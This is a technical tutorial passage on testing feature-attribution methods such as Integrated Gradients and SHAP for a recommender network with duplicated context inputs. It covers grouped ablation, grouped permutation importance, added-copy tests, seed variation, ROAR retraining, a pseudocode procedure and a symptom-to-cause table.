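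### Listing the copies and adding up the scores

The first step is to find the copies by comparing the dataset's columns and grouping those whose values match in every row. This misses copies in another form, such as a price in dollars and the same price in cents, so it also helps to test whether any column exactly determines another.

As Sarpong and Commey propose, a study should also state the choices behind its attributions, including how the method fills in absent features, which baseline it compares the input with, and which path it follows. With repeated inputs, the study should add whether the target was a logit or a margin, and whether it kept the signs when summing the copies' attributions.

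The numerical check compares the sum of the attributions with the change in the network's output from the baseline to the input. For the constructed recommender with a baseline of zeros, the attributions are +9, −9, +1 and 0. They sum to 1, and the margin rises from 0 to 1, so completeness holds. A mismatch would mean that IG used too few steps, SHAP had sampling error or the baseline was not the intended one.

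Passing this check doesn't show whether the context matters. Four scores of 0.25 would also pass, as would the attributions for the first film's constructed logit, which sum to 10 but concern a different question. Kernel SHAP always passes because its regression forces the attributions to have the correct sum.

### Changing a single case

The next checks change some features of one real case and measure the margin again. Changing the context means setting it from 1 to 0 for the constructed recommender and from 1 to −1 for the control.

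| Change to the constructed case | Recommender's margin | Control's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Swap o1 and o2 | −1 | −1 |
| Change both context copies | 1 | −1 |
| Change only c1 | −8 | −1 |
| Change only c2 | 10 | 1 |

Swapping the option features reverses the choice in both constructed networks, so both depend on the films. The swap would also reveal a preference for one position. If the recommender always added 3 points to the first film, its margin would go from 4 to 2 instead of from 1 to −1. The average of those two margins, 3, is the preference for the first position. But the swap doesn't show whether the context matters, since both networks give the same result.

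Changing all the copies together does show this. The recommender's logits fall from 10 and 9 to 1 and 0, but its constructed margin stays at 1, while the control's choice flips. This tied-copy ablation is similar to how Heuss and colleagues mask the same feature in every document of a ranking.

One replacement value and one case are not enough, however. If both films had a favourite actor, the control's constructed margin would be 0 for either context, and the check would miss the context's effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes experiments that can be adapted for continuous features. Each example had 20 versions, with one feature's values spread evenly within 10 per cent of its range on either side of its real value. The average output for the higher values was compared with the average for the lower ones to find which direction raised the output. With repeated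 inputs, all copies of the feature should move by the same amount.

Changing only one copy creates an input that never occurs and gives the recommender a constructed margin of −8 or 10. Each change is exactly what that copy's attribution predicts, so an analyst who ablates one position at a time might conclude that the context drives the choice. The result still helps with diagnosis because it shows that both copies affect the margin and that their effects cancel.

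Deletion tests can lead to the same mistake. If we rank the constructed recommender's features by absolute attribution and set c1, then c2, then o1 to zero, the margin goes from 1 to −8, back to 1 and then to 0. The first deletion flips the choice, which would count in favour of the ranking in such a test. If we delete the copies c1 and c2 together as one feature, the margin stays at 1 until o1 is also deleted.

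### Comparing totals and baselines

The check on signs needs no further runs of the network. For each group, we compare the signed total of the attributions with the total of their absolute values. In the constructed recommender, the context's totals are 0 and 18, which shows that the attributions to its copies cancel. A group with a signed total of 0 in a single case can still have an effect that the chosen baseline doesn't reveal.

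Large scores that cancel also occur in practice. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain a regression with interaction terms that predicted Boston house values in thousands of dollars. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax rate received a score of 448. The average value was about 22.5, so completeness requires the other features' scores to add up to roughly −465. Across all the houses, access to highways, which is strongly correlated with the tax rate in these data, had scores as low as −400.

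Borgonovo and colleagues then plotted the predictions that SHAP had averaged to get the tax score, and found that one was about −1,000. Plotting these predictions is an easy way to check for off-distribution inputs. In the constructed recommender, real margins lie between −1 and 1, but SHAP with a baseline of zeros also evaluates inputs with margins of −9, −8, 9 and 10.

To check the baseline, we recompute the attributions against several realistic cases, including one that changes only the context and one that changes only the films. The table gives signed totals for each constructed network, which are the same for IG and Baseline Shapley:

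| Baseline | Recommender: context, films | Control: context, films |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Other context, same films | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Same context, no favourite actors | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Only the first two baselines give the context credit in the control, and the all-zeros baseline is unrealistic there because c is always 1 or −1. When the baseline differs from the input only in the context, the context's total attribution equals the change in the margin from the tied-copy ablation, by completeness. A disagreement between the two checks then points to an error in the software or in the list of copies.

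### Shuffling whole groups across a dataset

A single case may be unusual, so the next check uses a whole dataset. It moves the context's values between cases at random, keeping the copies in each case equal, and measures how much accuracy falls. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define the importance of a group G this way:

importance of G = average loss with G shuffled − average loss with the original data

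The loss is any measure of error. Shuffling moves all the group's values from one case together, so relations within the group survive.

Suppose that in a constructed dataset exactly one of the two films always has a favourite actor. Both contexts are equally common and independent of the films. In the recommender's data, users always choose the film with the favourite actor. In the control's data, users with c = −1 choose the other film. Both constructed networks are then always right, and shuffling gives these average accuracies:

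| What we shuffle in the constructed data | Recommender | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Context, copies tied | 100% | 50% |
| Only c1 | 75% | 75% |
| Option features, as a pair | 50% | 50% |

Shuffling only c1 lowers accuracy by the same amount whether or not the context matters, so only the tied shuffle distinguishes the two networks. In the recommender, the shuffled copy disagrees with c2 in half the cases, and the resulting margin of about 9 or −9 picks a film at random. In the control, c1 matters only when the first film has the actor, and its shuffled value is wrong in half of those cases.

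Adding up the losses from separate shuffles doesn't reliably give the loss from shuffling the features together. In both constructed networks, shuffling either c1 or c2 alone lowers the score by 25 points, but shuffling them together lowers it by nothing in the recommender and by 50 points in the control. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), which estimates bicycle traffic from many groups of features, also warns against summing such scores, because each shuffle leaves every other feature known. It instead permutes whole groups, repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results over different training and test splits.

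Accuracy can also hide some effects. If a network uses the context in a way that helps as often as it hurts, shuffling will change many choices while accuracy stays about the same. Recording the number of changed choices as well would reveal this.

### Adding a copy

We can test whether the number of copies affects the scores by adding a copy and recomputing them, without retraining the network. We add an input position that repeats an existing one and divide the existing position's weights between the two. Predictions on real inputs stay the same, so the scores of the option features and the group total for the context should too.

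The constructed function ReLU(2c + o − 2) shows what can go wrong. With c = o = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the output is 1, and the Shapley values are 1/2 each because neither feature has an effect alone. After the split, the function is

ReLU(c1 + c2 + o − 2)

which needs all three features, so o's Shapley value falls to 1/3. Treating the copies as one player restores the 1/2. Under IG, o gets 1/3 before and after the split, as the chain rule guarantees. A change under this test reveals that a score depends on how many positions hold the context. But the test says nothing about whether the context deserves its credit, and the constructed recommender passes it without difficulty.

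*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) applies an added-copy test to measures of how well features predict an outcome. In its worked example, the outcome is true if f1 is true and at least one of f2 and f3 is. When the payoff for a set of features is the amount of information it carries about the outcome, the Shapley values of f1, f2 and f3 are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three copies of f1 lowers the value of f1 to 0.15, the same as each copy, and raises f2 and f3 to 0.18 each, which puts them at the top of the ranking.

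Catav and colleagues see this as a serious flaw for a scientist who measures several proteins driven by the same mechanism. But most of the drop comes from splitting the attribution among copies. The four copies of f1 still total about 0.6, so adding them together would keep the mechanism in first place.

The next experiment used data on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients and added three copies of the top-ranked gene. The gene that had been third moved to first place. The paper's proposed score, which takes a feature's largest marginal contribution instead of the average, left the top five unchanged. This score gives every copy the full credit, so the scores no longer add up to the payoff. The experiment trained a new logistic regression for each set of features, so it is evidence about the usefulness of genes rather than about attributions for one fixed network.

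*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) is closer to how SHAP is usually used. It trained a neural network on labels from a known formula, then added two redundant and two irrelevant features and trained it again. The SHAP scores changed considerably, and summing the redundant features' scores did not recover the original values. Retraining may also have changed the function the network learned, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra features on SHAP. Splitting the weights of a fixed network avoids this ambiguity.

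### Retraining with new seeds and planted answers

Retraining the network on the same data and settings with new random seeds shows which scores depend on the seed. We measure how much each position's score and each group's total vary between runs. If a group's total is stable but its split among the copies varies, this suggests that the data and settings do not determine how much the network relies on each copy.

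Agreement between runs doesn't rule out an error that every run shares, such as a large absolute total for the context. DASH's averaging doesn't remove such an error either.

Testing attribution methods on a problem with a known answer can reveal an error they share. We keep the real inputs, replace the labels with ones generated by a known rule, and train the same architecture in the same way. We do this once for each of two rules. Under the first, the choice depends only on the option features, so the context's signed attributions for the margin should sum to nearly zero. Under the second, the context reverses the preference, as in the control, so it must receive credit when the baseline contains the other context.

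AttributionLab found that a network doesn't always learn the planted rule in full, so the tied shuffle should confirm what the network uses before anyone judges the attributions. Even then, success shows only that the method works for this architecture on these rules. The network someone wants to explain may have learned something harder to attribute. Randomising the weights is a poor substitute for these tests, because the constructed recommender passes that check even though the context keeps its 95 per cent share of absolute credit.

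### Removing features and retraining

A deletion test doesn't show whether accuracy falls because the deleted features were informative or because the network has never seen inputs with gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution and replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking is supposed to be.

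Retraining can recover most of the lost accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. Networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent, averaged over five runs. About 63 of the 76 points lost without retraining were therefore due to unfamiliar inputs.

By this measure, IG and plain gradients were no better than random rankings at finding the informative pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Removing pixels in the order given by Deep SHAP or IG did not lower accuracy until 70 per cent were gone.

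These results are weaker evidence against the two methods than they look, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every member of a redundant set is removed, so they test several levels of removal. In the constructed dataset, a network with a constant term for each option would stay at 100 per cent accuracy after losing any single position. The context is irrelevant, and o1 and o2 can each be inferred from the other because exactly one film has the actor. Accuracy would fall to 50 per cent only if both option features were removed.

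ROAR detects the main error in the constructed recommender. The features c1 and c2 rank highest by absolute attribution, yet a network retrained without them is still always right. This shows that the task doesn't require the context, but not that the original network ignored it.

The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in a collection of 200 bird species, without using a network to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one solid block. They then blurred ordinary attribution maps, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a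 later variant of the test.

ROAR can also test explanations of a margin. *GANMEX* (2020) sorts the classes into pairs, removes the features that favour one member of a pair over the other, and trains a new classifier for each pair. When inputs are repeated, the test should remove whole groups of copies, so that the new classifier can't use a remaining copy in place of a removed one.

### Where ablation can mislead

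Keeping the copies equal prevents one kind of off-distribution input, but changing the context can create others. If a program shows long films only on free evenings, a shuffled dataset will contain long films on busy evenings. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses two correlated features, whose values lie close to a diagonal, to illustrate the general problem. Shuffling one feature spreads the test points over the whole square, so random forests and neural networks have to extrapolate, which makes the shuffled features seem too important.

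Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle to avoid this. One of their methods converts the data to a normal distribution, predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back. In the Boston regression, the importance of the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to 0.72. The correction generally made much less difference for their neural network and random forest, so the severity of the problem depends on how erratically a model behaves away from its data.

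Restricted shuffling of single positions fails for exact copies. Each copy predicts the other perfectly, which leaves no prediction errors to shuffle, so both get zero importance even in the control. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) reports that strong correlations also cancel the importance of single variables. Its method first groups the variables, then shuffles each group conditional on the rest. For repeated context, that means taking a replacement from a real case with similar options and writing it into every copy.

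Interactions cause a different problem. In the constructed control, the network is 50 points more accurate than guessing, and shuffling either the context or the films removes all 50 points. Au and colleagues point out that each shuffle destroys the whole interaction, so the losses are not shares of a total. Shapley values for the groups would assign 25 points to each.

Ablation can also miss the importance of features that back each other up, because removing one leaves the other in place. Au and colleagues simulated this with three groups of ten features, in which the second group was a nearly exact copy of the first. Shuffling either of these two groups raised a trained model's error by about 2.6, compared with 1.75 for the third group. But removing either one and retraining changed the error by at most 0.01, compared with 1.01 for the third group. The trained model therefore used both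 groups, even though one would have been enough.

*MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that ranks AI models for a given dataset and has a structure much like the constructed one. The network receives the dataset's description alongside each candidate's. Any part of the score that depends only on the dataset is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Cai and colleagues compared the effect of leaving out one block of features with Shapley values for the blocks. A candidate's name and its written description were each informative alone but added little to each other, so leaving out one at a time understated the importance of both.

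Removing pairs of groups reveals such backups, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 with 20 groups. A third backup could still hide the effect when a pair is removed.

### The procedure in pseudocode

```
groups = sets of positions that are equal in every row of the data
margin = logit of the chosen option - logit of its rival
         (keep the same two options throughout)

ONE CASE x  (repeat for several cases)
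  for each baseline b:
      A = attributions of the margin at x, measured from b
      compare sum(A) with margin(x) - margin(b)
      for each group G:
          record sum of A over G and sum of |A| over G
  record the margin after swapping the two options' features
  for each group G:
      for several values v that G takes in real cases:
          set every position in G to v; record the margin
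      for each position p in G:
          change p alone; record the margin   # diagnosis only

WHOLE DATASET
  for each context group, then for the option features as a block:
      repeat 20 times:
          move the block's values between cases, keeping copies equal
          record accuracy and the share of choices that change
  repeat the shuffle for pairs of blocks that may be backups

CHANGED OR RETRAINED NETWORKS
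  split one position's weights with a new copy; recompute A
  retrain with 10 seeds; compare scores and group totals
  retrain on labels that ignore the context; recompute A
  retrain on labels that need the context; recompute A
  remove each group, then pairs of groups; retrain; record accuracy
```

The numbers of repeats are starting points. If the results still vary a lot, more are needed.

### From symptom to likely cause

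| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Attributions don't add up to the change in the margin | Too few IG steps, sampling error or the wrong baseline |
| The context has a high score for each logit but a signed total near zero for the margin | A term that all the options share |
| A group's absolute total is large and its signed total is near zero | Copies that cancel |
| Changing one copy moves the margin, but changing all of them does not | The network's response to an input that never occurs |
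| SHAP averages outputs far outside the range of real ones | Off-distribution mixtures of input and baseline |
| An option feature scores zero, but changing it alters the choice | The feature equals its baseline value |
| Swapping the options doesn't reverse the margin | A preference for a position, or different weights for each option |
| An option feature's SHAP score changes when the context gains a copy | SHAP is treating the copies as separate players |
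| The copies' scores vary between seeds, but their signed total does not | Training leaves the split undetermined |
| Shuffling either of two groups has little effect, but shuffling both lowers accuracy | Backup features |
| Losses from separate shuffles add up to more than the loss from shuffling everything | An interaction between groups, or copies shuffled separately |
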